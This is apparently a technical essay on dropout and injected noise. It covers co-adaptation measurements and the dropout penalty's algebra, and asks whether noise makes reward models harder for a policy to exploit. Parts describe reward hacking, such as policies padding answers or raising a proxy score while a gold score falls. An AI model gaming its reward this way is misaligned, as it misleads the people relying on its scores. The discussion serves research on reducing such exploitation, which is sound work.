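# Dropout and Injected Noise: Their Effects on Co-adaptation and on the Exploitation of Learned Objectives

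## Dropout, injected noise and exploitation: the basic ideas

Dropout is a method of training neural networks in which a random selection of units is switched off at each training step. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced it under that name in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*. They proposed it as a remedy for overfitting, in which a large network fits chance details of its training examples and then does badly on new ones. Dropout is one of many methods that inject noise, which means deliberately adding random numbers to some part of the training process. Both dropout and other injected noise change the solution that a network reaches. One argument is that this change also leaves fewer errors to exploit when another system learns to raise the network's output.

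A neural network is a long calculation made of simple parts called units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation, which becomes an input to units in the next layer. Units between the network's input and its output are called hidden units. The training loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on the training examples. Each training step computes how the loss changes with each weight (the gradient) and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

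### The dropout procedure

Each time they presented a training example, Hinton and colleagues omitted each hidden unit with probability one half, so that no unit could depend on particular other units being present. In *Dropout* (2014), Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues let the probability vary. Here p is the keep probability, the chance that a unit stays, and q = 1 − p is the drop rate. One training step runs as follows.

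1. For each training example, draw a mask: an independent random choice for every unit in the layer, 1 with probability p and 0 with probability q.
2. Multiply each activation by its entry in the mask, so that dropped units output zero.
3. Divide the activations of the kept units by p.
4. Compute the loss and its gradient on this thinned network. Weights attached to a dropped unit receive no change from that example.
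5. Average the gradients over the batch of examples, update the weights, and throw the masks away.

After training there is no mask. Every unit contributes, and nothing needs rescaling.

Dividing by p keeps the average activation unchanged. With p = 0.5, an activation of 3 becomes 6 half of the time and 0 the other half, which still averages 3, so the next layer receives on average what the full network will send it after training. Hinton and colleagues instead left the kept activations alone and halved the outgoing weights after training. Srivastava and colleagues call the two versions equivalent, given suitable learning rates and starting weights. *A Selective Overview of Deep Learning* (2019) calls the version that divides during training by its usual name, inverted dropout. Papers also differ in what they mean by p. In the *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), p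 is the chance of being dropped, so p = 0.2 means dropping 20% of units on average, rather than the 80% it means when p is the chance of being kept.

A layer of n units has 2ⁿ possible masks, so training samples from a very large set of thinned networks that share their weights, and most of them are never sampled. The full network approximates the average of their predictions with little compute, and apparently does so well. On images of handwritten digits, Srivastava and colleagues needed to average about 50 sampled networks per image to match the error rate of the single full network. The gains from dropout in that paper varied. With dropout in every layer, the error rate on photographs of house numbers fell from 3.95 to 2.55 per cent. On newswire articles it fell only from 31.05 to 29.62 per cent, and with training sets of 100 or 500 digits dropout gave no improvement. Training also took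 two to three times as long with dropout.

### Where noise can enter

A mask multiplies activations by random values. Other methods inject noise into the inputs, activations or weights. Denoising autoencoders, for example, learn to reconstruct a clean input from a corrupted copy. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, noise can also be injected into the reward.

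Noise can be multiplicative or additive wherever it enters. Multiplicative noise grows with the signal. Srivastava and colleagues replaced the dropout mask with a Gaussian multiplier of mean 1 and variance (1 − p)/p, matching the mean and variance of the mask after division by p. At p = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for an activation of 10 and 0.1 for an activation of 0.1. The results were as good as with ordinary dropout or slightly better (0.95 against 1.08 per cent error on handwritten digits, 12.5 against 12.6 per cent on small photographs), so setting units exactly to zero does not seem essential to the effect.

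Additive noise has the same size whatever the signal, so a network can reduce its effect by making its activations larger and the weights applied to them smaller. This does not work against multiplicative noise, which grows with the signal. The difference matters when weights produce large contributions of opposite sign that cancel each other, because multiplicative noise adds a large disturbance to each contribution and the disturbances do not cancel.

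Training with injected noise is older than the name "dropout". In 1990 Stephen Hanson published the stochastic delta rule, which treats each weight as a random variable and adjusts both its mean and its spread during training. Frazier-Logue and Hanson (2018), in *Dropout is a special case of the stochastic delta rule*, later claimed dropout as an instance of it. The claim comes from the inventor of the older method and holds only loosely, since dropout silences all of a unit's outgoing connections together at a fixed rate, whereas the delta rule draws each weight separately and lets the noise die away. Also in 1990, Carlo Séquin and Reed Clay trained networks with deliberate faults to make them robust to failures, and in 1992 they argued that such training could improve generalisation too. Judd and Munro, in *Nets with Unreliable Hidden Nodes Learn Error-Correcting Codes*, made hidden units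 misfire at random by flipping the sign of their activations, and mentioned setting them to zero as an alternative. Networks trained with more frequent misfires coped better with misfires afterwards. Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, added Gaussian noise to the weights to limit how much information they could hold. The later dropout work differed partly in using more noise. Srivastava and colleagues note that 5 per cent noise typically suits denoising autoencoders best, while their rescaling let them drop 20 per cent of the inputs and half of the hidden units.

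### Learned objectives and their exploitation

The networks discussed so far are trained to lower a fixed loss. In many current systems, a trained network also supplies the target for another one. A learned objective is a trained model whose output a second system learns to increase. The standard example is a reward model. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a network learns from these comparisons to give each answer a score that predicts which one people would prefer. The policy, the model trained against the objective, then learns to produce answers with high scores. A value function (a network that predicts future reward), a learned simulator or a language model acting as judge can also serve as a learned objective.

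The proxy score is the score that training raises. A gold score is a more trusted score used only as a check. Exploitation, also known as reward hacking, occurs when the policy raises the proxy score through errors in that score, so that the gold score stalls or falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use a stricter criterion in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, counting only the regime in which the true reward strictly decreases as overoptimisation.

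Answer length is a simple example. Suppose the longer answer was nearly always the better one in the comparisons used to train the reward model. The reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality, so the policy learns to pad its answers, and beyond some point they get longer without getting better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) present this as a thought experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, but report in a footnote that they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred a short one.

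*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research non-profit FAR.AI, points out that when a helper model provides the training signal, training partly rewards exploiting the helper, and the "adversary" may simply be gradient descent. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists "evaluator–policy co-adaptation" among the causes of reward hacking. In that paper, the term means that the evaluator and policy adjust to each other during training. Dropout was meant to prevent a different kind of co-adaptation, between units inside one network.

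Human comparisons are too expensive for a careful measurement of exploitation, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train and validate proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and with reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's weights. They measured how far optimisation had gone by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much a probability distribution has shifted.

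The proxy score kept rising with d, roughly in a straight line at larger distances. The gold score rose with it at first, then flattened, peaked and fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α determines the early gain, and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. In the best-of-n case, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β), so halving β doubles both the peak score and the distance at which it occurs. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted a run that went up to n = 60,000. They treated the gap between the proxy and gold scores as an indication of how far the policy had exploited the proxy, and found almost the same gap for policies with 1.2 billion and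 6 billion parameters.

The fall in the gold score carries information about what kind of error is at work. Imagine a proxy that equals the gold score plus independent random error, both following bell curves. An answer whose proxy score lies x above average then has an expected gold score above average by

x · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error)).

With equal variances, half of every apparent gain is real, so the gold score climbs more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. The measured gold score does eventually fall, so simple random error of this kind cannot fully explain the results. Gao and colleagues expect that most of the decline comes from answers outside the range on which the reward model trained, where features that used to track quality no longer do, but they did not isolate this effect in an experiment.

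It is unclear how far the curve generalises, because a model stood in for people. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up misses any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. That study used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

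Aouad and colleagues returned to the problem with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how much more data helps. By their account, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed to the policy. The useful divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of it (the natural logarithm of 10). Since it takes so much more data to justify a little more divergence, an easy change to training that made the reward model itself harder to exploit would be worth having.

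### Three questions and one argument

Noise can meet a learned objective in three places, and it is easy to take evidence about one for evidence about another.

A developer can apply dropout while the reward model learns from comparisons, then switch it off so that the policy trains against a fixed function. Any effect on exploitation then depends on whether dropout left the reward model with fewer errors for the policy to find.

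Developers can also keep noise on while the policy trains against the finished objective. They might draw a fresh dropout mask for each answer the reward model scores, or add random numbers to the reward. A policy that learns from many noisy scores responds mainly to their average, so it should still be able to learn to exploit an error that persists under most masks.

Dropout can also be applied to the policy's own network. This changes how the policy learns and what it tries, but it doesn't change the errors in a fixed objective.

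The argument for noise as a protection against exploitation is chiefly about noise while the objective is being trained. Set out as premises, it runs:

1. Noise during training penalises a unit's dependence on particular partners.
2. Cancelling weights, large weights of opposite sign whose contributions nearly offset each other on the training data, are such a dependence.
3. Training with noise therefore removes them.
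4. The errors that a policy can exploit come from brittle structure of this kind.
5. So a network trained with noise has less left in it to exploit.

Premises 1 to 3 concern the inside of a network, and researchers can check them by examining its weights. Even among these, the step to premise 3 is weaker than it looks, because a penalty discourages cancelling weights without ruling them out. Training will keep them wherever they lower the loss by more than the penalty.

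Premise 4 connects the weights to the policy, and it has the least support from the original dropout papers. Their benchmarks measured error on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data, while a policy under optimisation moves towards answers unlike any of those examples. The length case already casts doubt on the premise. A reward model might spread its preference for long answers over thousands of units, any half of which would be enough to preserve it. That error is exploitable without being brittle, and dropout would create little pressure to remove it. Premise 5 needs further support, because a policy can exploit a single error if it can reach it and the error raises the reward enough.

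## What co-adaptation is and how it has been measured

Hinton and colleagues called hidden units feature detectors because each comes to respond to some pattern in the input. They defined a detector as co-adapted when it is "only helpful in the context of several other specific feature detectors". The argument about exploitation assumes that noise penalises this dependence, so it matters what the definition covers and whether anyone has observed dropout reducing co-adaptation.

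Dropout was originally expected to help because a large network can fit a small training set almost perfectly in many different ways, most of which rely on detectors that work well together only on the training examples. Srivastava and colleagues later traced the problem to the gradient, which determines how each unit should change given what all the others are doing. Suppose unit A responds too strongly to a few training images. Unit B can lower the loss by subtracting the excess on those images, and the gradient then leaves A unchanged. If a new image activates A without B, the error returns. With a dropout rate of one half, B is dropped half the times that A responds too strongly, and the gradient then corrects A directly. When A is dropped, B subtracts an excess that isn't there, so the gradient corrects B too.

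Srivastava and colleagues compare co-adaptation to a conspiracy. One conspiracy of fifty people needs everyone to play their part, while ten conspiracies of five can survive several failures. If each person independently plays their part with probability 0.9, the large conspiracy succeeds about 0.5 per cent of the time, and at least one of the small ones succeeds more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

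### Error rates with and without dropout

The original evidence was mostly about accuracy. The table lists the main results of Hinton and colleagues, along with any differences besides hidden-layer dropout between the two sides of each comparison.

| Task | Without dropout | With dropout | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 160 errors in 10,000 | 130, or 110 with input pixels dropped too | Earlier published baseline; limit on weight size |
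| Handwritten digits, network pre-trained without labels | 88 to 103 errors in five runs | 77 to 83 errors | Input pixels dropped too |
| Speech recognition | 22.7% | 19.7% | Learning rate |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 16.6% | 15.6% | One extra layer |
| Photographs, 1,000 classes | 48.6% | 42.4% | Two extra large layers |

The networks in the last two rows differ in architecture as well as in dropout. In the 1,000-class experiment, according to the paper's appendix, the network without dropout lacked two large layers because they overfitted badly without it. For speech and photographs, the team also chose the architecture that did best with dropout on held-out data, which favoured dropout. The pre-trained digit networks give the cleanest comparison. The worst of their five dropout runs beat the best run without dropout.

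Even a clean gain in accuracy would not show that dropout works by reducing co-adaptation, because dropout changes several things at once. It approximately averages many thinned networks and makes activations smaller and sparser. In an experiment by Srivastava and colleagues, the mean activation fell from about 2.0 to about 0.7. Dropout is also often combined with a max-norm constraint, which limits the length of each unit's incoming weight vector. On handwritten digits with one fixed architecture, replacing an ordinary penalty on large weights with max-norm reduced the error from 1.62 to 1.35 per cent, and adding dropout reduced it to 1.05. Nearly half of the improvement therefore came without dropout. Any of these effects could reduce overfitting without changing how much units depend on particular partners, so testing for reduced co-adaptation requires measurements inside the network.

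### Duplicates, cancelling units and exclusive-or

Co-adaptation is easy to confuse with correlation, redundancy, and interaction. Two units are correlated if their activations rise and fall together. They are redundant if each supplies information that the other also supplies. They interact if the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Small examples show how two units can have one of these properties without another.

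Two units can be perfectly correlated and fully redundant without being co-adapted in Hinton's sense. For example, two duplicate units might each output h and contribute h/2 to a network whose correct output is h. Removing either one leaves h/2, which is closer to the correct output than zero, so each unit helps on its own.

If the same two activations instead have weights of +10 and −9, the output is still h and the correlation is still perfect. Removing the second unit gives 10h and removing the first gives −9h, both much further from h than the zero that results from removing both. Each unit helps only when the other is present, so the two are clearly co-adapted, but correlation alone cannot distinguish this from harmless duplication.

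Exclusive-or is a function whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations of inputs are equally common, neither input alone gives any information about the output. Each input is useful only with the other, so exclusive-or fits the definition of co-adaptation even though this dependence is not a fault. Adding a separate effect from each input cannot reproduce the function, because the outputs for (0,0) and (1,1) would then have the same total as those for (1,0) and (0,1), whereas the totals for exclusive-or are 0 and 2.

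The dependence does not have to lie between hidden units, however. One network computes exclusive-or as

max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1),

where the second hidden unit only does damage without the first. Another computes it as

max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁),

where each hidden unit gets one of the two positive cases right by itself. Dropout in the hidden layer favours the second network, whose contributions are smaller and never cancel. But both of its hidden units still need both inputs. Dropout can therefore push a necessary dependence to another place in the network, but removing it altogether would mean losing the function.

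The definition therefore covers both useful and harmful dependence. The worry about overfitting applies only to dependence that lowers the loss on the training data but fails on other data. Cancelling units are most important to the argument about exploitation, so it matters whether each measurement would detect them.

### Visible features and correlated activations

Srivastava and colleagues looked for co-adaptation by visually inspecting learned features. They trained two autoencoders (networks that reproduce their input) on handwritten digits, each with a single hidden layer of 256 units, and used dropout with p = 0.5 in one of them. They displayed each hidden unit's incoming weights as an image. Without dropout, the images looked like noise; with dropout, they showed edges, strokes and spots. They concluded that dropout breaks up co-adaptation and that this is probably the main reason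 dropout lowers error on new data. However, the two autoencoders had similar reconstruction errors on test images, so the experiment does not show that the change in features improves performance. Also, a unit whose weights look like noise does not necessarily depend on particular other units.

Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, repeated the comparison and found that how the features looked depended on the starting weights. Without dropout, a standard random initialisation reproduced the noisy pictures, while much smaller starting weights, with a standard deviation of 0.001, produced faint outlines of digits. Some of the noise in the original pictures may have been left over from the starting weights.

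The same paper proposes measuring co-adaptation by the covariance between the activations of every pair of units in a layer, on the reasoning that units that rely on each other become highly correlated. Both dropout and more training data lowered this covariance in networks trained to classify photographs. To test whether the covariance mattered in itself, Cogswell and colleagues added a penalty on it to the training loss. On a set of photographs in 10 classes, accuracy was 75.2 per cent with neither method, 77.5 with dropout and 79.7 with the penalty. With 100 classes, it was 38.5 per cent with neither, 43.6 with dropout and 40.3 with the penalty. On a larger collection of photographs, the penalty reduced covariance far more than dropout did, but dropout alone usually gave better accuracy, so lower covariance cannot account for all of dropout's benefit.

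Cogswell and colleagues also planted a misleading correlation in the training data. Each image held two digits side by side, and in training a left digit from 0 to 4 always came with a right digit from 5 to 9. The test images had no such link. Dropout raised accuracy on the right digit, where the bias was stronger, from 96.75 to 97.39 per cent, and on the left digit from 97.94 to 98.45 per cent. The difference between the two gains is smaller than the variation between runs, so dropout seems to have improved accuracy generally, with little sign that it removed the planted cue in particular. The cue was a regularity in the training data, and a network could learn it without any fragile arrangement of units.

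### Interaction strength

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, measured interaction directly. They treated the units in a layer as players in a cooperative game, with the network's output as the score. For units i and j and a set S of other units left switched on, the interaction is

Δf = f(S with i and j) − f(S with i) − f(S with j) + f(S).

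Their measure averages Δf over many sets S, weighting each set size equally, and takes the absolute value of that average as the strength of the interaction. If the two units simply add their effects to the output, Δf is zero.

Of the three small cases, this measure misses the cancelling pair. Duplicates that add their effects score zero, as they should. Exclusive-or scores 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 when both inputs are 1, a strong interaction that the task requires. The cancelling pair scores h − 10h + 9h + 0, which is also zero, because 10h and −9h are simply added. If the score is the squared error instead of the output, the same pair scores −180h² and the duplicates only 0.5h². In a deep network, the later layers do more than add, so cancellation would usually affect the output measure too. Zhang and colleagues also tried the training loss as the score in one network and report that it behaved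 similarly. Still, a low interaction strength measured on the output is weak evidence that cancelling pairs are absent.

They also offer a proof that dropout weakens interactions. It divides the interaction between two units into contributions from patterns that involve different numbers of the surrounding units. If dropout keeps r of the s surrounding units, the contribution from patterns that involve k of them falls to a fraction C(r,k)/C(s,k) of its former value, where C(r,k) is the number of ways of choosing k items from r. With s = 10 and r = 5, patterns involving one surrounding unit keep 50 per cent of their contribution, those involving two keep 22 per cent and those involving three keep 8 per cent. Dropout thus weakens dependences among many units the most, as Hinton and colleagues had expected.

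The proof that the total shrinks assumes that most of the contributions have the same sign. This assumption fails when positive and negative contributions largely cancel. For example, if patterns with one surrounding unit contribute +10 and patterns with two contribute −9, the total is 1. After masking, they contribute +5 and about −2, and the total rises to about 3. The proof also describes only what masking does to a given network, so finding out which weights training will reach requires experiments.

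In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on a tenth of the usual photographs, to make overfitting more likely, and measured accuracy and interaction strength. Here are the results for two standard architectures, AlexNet and VGG-11, with interaction strengths in units of 10⁻⁷.

| Drop rate (q) | AlexNet accuracy | AlexNet interaction | VGG-11 accuracy | VGG-11 interaction |
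|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.2% | 21.73 | 61.9% | 9.26 |
| 0.1 | 67.1% | 15.90 | 61.7% | 9.21 |
| 0.3 | 66.6% | 8.77 | 61.5% | 9.15 |
| 0.5 | 67.5% | 8.39 | 60.9% | 8.01 |
| 0.7 | 66.1% | 5.24 | 58.1% | 6.17 |
| 0.9 | 57.0% | 3.93 | 28.5% | 2.69 |

Interaction strength fell at every step in both networks. At a drop rate of 0.5, it was down 61 per cent in AlexNet, where accuracy rose slightly, but only 14 per cent in VGG-11, where accuracy fell. A direct penalty on interaction reduced VGG-11's interaction strength to 0.01 and raised its accuracy to 66.3 per cent, so weaker interactions did not cause the loss of accuracy under dropout. The noise seems to have harmed accuracy in some other way. In BERT, a language model that the team trained to classify the sentiment of short texts, a drop rate of 0.5 reduced interaction strength by about a third and raised accuracy from 76.3 to 77.1 per cent.

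Zhang and colleagues tested the link between interaction and overfitting by giving 5 per cent of the training images random incorrect labels. They trained the networks until they had learned nearly all of these labels, then compared interactions between patches of the images. On digits, the average interaction strength was 0.0036 for mislabelled images and 0.0022 for ordinary ones. On photographs of faces it was 0.0117 and 0.0065, but on a third set of images the gap was small, 0.0029 against 0.0026. Computing these values exactly takes too long, so the team estimated them from small samples of images and patches. The results fit the idea that memorised exceptions require more complicated combinations of features, but they do not show whether dropout removes those combinations or mainly weakens the others.

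### Removing units after training

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, switched off units in trained networks one after another, in random order, and recorded how fast accuracy fell. This test would be sensitive to a cancelling pair, because removing one unit of the pair leaves a large error. It would also be sensitive to a single indispensable unit, so it measures reliance on units more generally. Networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same photographs with true labels, the five that did best on new images lost accuracy more slowly than the five that did worst.

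Morcos and colleagues expected dropout to give only limited protection in this test, even though it also removes units during training. A network that has memorised its examples can guard against dropout by copying important information into several units. It needs only enough copies to withstand the drop rate used in training, and at higher rates it could be as fragile as before.

They trained networks on handwritten digits with drop rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, using either true or fully random labels. All the networks lost very little training accuracy while the share of removed units stayed below the drop rate used in training. Above that rate, the networks with random labels soon began to fail, while those with true labels held up much better. The drop rate made little difference among the networks with true labels, so most of their extra robustness seems to have come from learning real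 regularities in the data. Dropout did discourage memorisation, since networks with random labels took longer to train and reached worse solutions at higher drop rates. But when networks memorised the labels anyway, dropout protected them against the removal of units only up to about the drop rate used in training.

This seems to conflict with the view of Srivastava and colleagues that copying units is a poor defence against dropout. The drop rate may explain the difference. If a network has two copies of a unit, a mask removes both 1 per cent of the time at a drop rate of 0.1 and 9 per cent of the time at 0.3. At 0.5, the rate that Srivastava and colleagues usually used, it removes both 25 per cent of the time, and the network needs five copies to reduce the chance of losing them all to about 3 per cent. Protecting a unit by copying it therefore takes more copies at high drop rates, which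 Morcos and colleagues did not test.

Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activation using its mean and spread over the current batch of examples. In tests, image classifiers trained with it withstood the removal of units consistently better than those trained without it. So dropout is not the only common training method that reduces reliance on single units, and it may not be the most effective.

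### Synergy and redundancy

Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, separated redundancy from useful dependence more explicitly. They divided the information that a group of units carries about a target, in their case the activity of the next layer, into three parts. Redundant information is available from several units separately, unique information from only one unit, and synergistic information only from several units taken together, as in exclusive-or.

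Proca and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of ten units each, using drop rates from 0 to 0.5, and compared 20 networks in each condition. Some networks learned to copy the first of two inputs, which requires no synergy, and others learned exclusive-or. Dropout increased redundancy in the hidden layers on both tasks.

They then removed units in order of synergy, starting with either the most or the least synergistic. With dropout, the copying networks kept working until more than half of their units were gone, even when the most synergistic were removed first. Dropout also let the exclusive-or networks lose more of their least synergistic units, but their accuracy still dropped quickly when the most synergistic were removed. In these networks, dropout protected information that units could duplicate, but gave little protection where the task required units to depend on one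 another.

Researchers have not agreed on how to compute synergy and redundancy, and different formulas can give very different values. Proca and colleagues used two formulas to check that their results were consistent, but acknowledge that neither has a meaningful practical interpretation. The removal experiment is stronger evidence because it uses the formulas only to set the order of removal.

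Their finding also seems to contradict that of Cogswell and colleagues, who found that dropout lowered covariance, which they treated as a measure of redundancy. Smaller activations may explain the disagreement. If every activation shrinks to a third of its size, every covariance shrinks to a ninth, but the correlations stay the same. The autoencoder experiment showed that dropout shrinks activations, so it could lower covariance without making units less redundant.

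### Redundancy without dropout

Redundancy may not be a reliable sign that dropout has changed a network's solution, because experiments on language models suggest that it also appears without dropout. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer, a part of the model that moves information between positions in a text, was disabled, another often compensated for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without any form of dropout, which the paper describes as surprising.

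The same study found that some late layers push down the score of the model's top-ranked word. If such a layer pushes down less when the score has already fallen, the model recovers part of the drop without any backup copy. That part of the compensation would come from weaker opposition between components rather than from duplication.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined individual attention heads, the smaller components that make up each attention layer. The experiment ran Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a million tokens (words or pieces of words) from its training data. It replaced a head's output with one from a different text and compared the change in the final score with the head's lost direct contribution. Many heads in later layers showed some repair, particularly on the 2 per cent of tokens where their direct contribution was largest.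 The repair was incomplete and varied from token to token.

A language model may therefore keep working after losing a component even if it was trained without dropout. Attributing such robustness to dropout requires a comparison with a matched model trained without it, which neither study of self-repair was designed to provide.

### Which sense of co-adaptation the evidence supports

There is fairly good evidence that dropout reduces reliance on individual units, but when Morcos and colleagues removed units from trained networks, dropout protected memorised labels only until the fraction removed reached about the drop rate. Zhang and colleagues' results support the claim that dropout reduces interaction, but only in a few networks and with no consistent gain in accuracy. The evidence that dropout reduces correlation is weaker, because the covariance results could partly reflect smaller activations.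 Proca and colleagues' results from small networks suggest that dropout increases redundancy.

None of these experiments isolates co-adaptation in Hinton's original sense, in which a unit helps only alongside particular other units and the combination fails on new data. They also didn't count weights that cancel each other out. The argument that dropout discourages such weights is based mainly on the mathematics of the dropout penalty.

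## Why random masking penalises large weights that cancel

The dropout penalty is the expected training loss under dropout minus the loss of the same network with nothing dropped. For a linear model with squared loss, a few lines of algebra give the exact penalty and show why it is high for large weights that cancel.

### The penalty for a linear model

A linear model multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the products, so its output is f = Σ wᵢxᵢ. Each product wᵢxᵢ is that input's contribution. If the target is y, the squared loss is (f − y)². Dropout with keep probability p and drop rate q = 1 − p randomly sets inputs to zero and divides the rest by p. This multiplies each contribution by a random number rᵢ, which equals 1/p with probability p and 0 with probability q. The expected loss follows in four steps.

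1. The mean of rᵢ is p × 1/p = 1, and the mean of rᵢ² is p × 1/p² = 1/p. The variance of rᵢ is therefore 1/p − 1 = q/p.
2. The masked output is f + D, where D = Σ (rᵢ − 1)wᵢxᵢ is the disturbance from the mask. Since every rᵢ has a mean of 1, D has a mean of zero.
3. The loss becomes (f + D − y)² = (f − y)² + 2(f − y)D + D². Averaged over masks, the middle term is zero, so dropout adds the mean of D² to the loss.
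4. Multiplying out D² gives a term (rᵢ − 1)(rⱼ − 1)wᵢxᵢwⱼxⱼ for every pair of inputs. If i and j differ, their masks are independent and the term averages zero. If i = j, it averages (q/p)wᵢ²xᵢ².

The dropout penalty on one example is therefore

(q/p) Σ wᵢ²xᵢ²,

and the penalty on the whole training set is the average of this over the data.

The masks in step 4 break the cancellation because they are independent. Without noise, two contributions a and b affect the output only through their sum, and (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab. If a and b are large and opposite, 2ab is large and negative and offsets most of a² + b². Independent masks remove the 2ab term from the penalty, so each contribution adds its full square regardless of the other's value.

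### Two inputs that always agree

Suppose a model has two inputs, both equal to 1 in every training example, and the target is always 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. At p = 0.5, the four possible masks are equally likely, and the table shows the output of three such models under each.

| Weights | Both kept | Only first kept | Only second kept | Neither kept | Dropout penalty |
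|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (10, −9) | 2 | 20 | −18 | 0 | 181 |

The penalty is the average squared distance of the four outputs from 1, which is 181 and matches the formula's 10² + 9². Training would settle at slightly smaller weights than (0.5, 0.5). The total loss is lowest when both weights are one third, where the output is only 2/3 but the penalty has fallen to 2/9.

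With dropout off, an optimiser that can move each input up or down by as much as 0.1 can raise the output by at most 0.1 × (|w₁| + |w₂|). This is 0.1 for each of the first two models and 1.9 for the cancelling one. Suppose the gold score is the average of the two inputs. With weights of (0.5, 0.5), the optimiser raises both inputs, and the gold score also rises by 0.1. With (10, −9), it raises the first input and lowers the second, so the gold score does not change and the whole gain of 1.9 is exploitation.

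In this small case, the full argument for dropout as a protection holds. The two inputs never disagreed in the data, so the model's response to disagreement was arbitrary, and the penalty made it small. With only two inputs, a small sum of squares also limits how much the optimiser can gain, though this link weakens as the number of inputs grows.

### Correlated inputs and ridge regression

This problem is familiar from regression with correlated variables. When two variables nearly always move together, the data constrain the sum of their weights much more tightly than the difference, so an ordinary least-squares fit can return large weights of opposite sign. A common remedy is ridge regression, which adds λ Σ wᵢ² to the squared loss for some constant λ. In neural networks, the same penalty is usually called weight decay, or L2 regularisation.

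Srivastava and colleagues showed that dropout in linear regression is equivalent, in expectation, to ridge regression with a separate penalty for each weight, scaled by the size of its input. If all the inputs have a mean square of 1, the penalties are equal and dropout is ordinary ridge regression with λ = q/p. *Comparing methods addressing multi-collinearity when developing prediction models* (2021) defines co-adaptation in regression as the degree to which one coefficient's value depends on the others.

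For two inputs with mean zero, mean square 1 and correlation c, dropout multiplies the sum of the least-squares weights by (1 + c)/(1 + c + λ) and their difference by (1 − c)/(1 − c + λ). If c = 0.99 and the least-squares weights are (10, −9), their sum is 1 and their difference is 19. At a drop rate of 0.1, the sum falls only to 0.95 but the difference falls to 1.57, which gives weights of about (1.26, −0.31). At a drop rate of 0.5, the weights are about (0.43, 0.24), both positive.

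This is an improvement if the original weights of 10 and −9 were an accident of a small sample, because dropout has then removed an error. But if the target really is 10x₁ − 9x₂, most of the information about it is in the small differences between the inputs, and at a drop rate of 0.5 the model misses about two thirds of the target's variation. The penalty is the same in both cases because it depends on the weights and inputs, not on whether the cancellation is useful.

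For one layer with squared loss, the mathematics supports premises 1 to 3 of the argument, although dropout shrinks cancelling weights and does not always remove them. The penalty also applies to large contributions that don't cancel. For example, the weights (1, 0) receive a larger penalty than (0.5, 0.5), even though (1, 0) uses only the first input.

The parallel with ridge regression also weakens in deeper networks. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) fitted a ridge penalty to imitate dropout in three-layer digit classifiers, then retrained them with that penalty in place of dropout. Median accuracy was 97.85 per cent, compared with 98.345 per cent for dropout and 97.86 per cent for no penalty.

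### Additive noise and Bishop's result

Masks are not the only noise that penalises cancelling weights. Add independent noise with a mean of zero and variance s² to each input of the linear model, and the disturbance to the output is Σ wᵢnᵢ, where nᵢ is the noise on input i. Its mean square is

s² Σ wᵢ²,

which is exactly the ridge penalty with λ = s². In the example with both inputs equal to 1, additive noise with s² = 1 gives the same penalties as dropout at p = 0.5, namely 0.5, 1 and 181. (Noise on the weights themselves would add s² Σ xᵢ² to the loss of this model. That does not depend on the weights, so it would not change the solution.)

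Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, analysed how additive input noise affects a network that need not be linear. He expanded the network's output to second order in the noise and found that the noise adds two terms to the squared loss. The first penalises the squared slopes of the output with respect to each input. The second multiplies the network's error by the curvature of its output, and is awkward to minimise directly because it can be negative.

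Bishop showed that the curvature term can be ignored at the solution. A flexible network with plenty of data minimises squared loss by giving the average target for each input. Errors above and below that average cancel, and the curvature term disappears to this order of approximation. The remaining penalty, for a single output, is

s² Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ)²,

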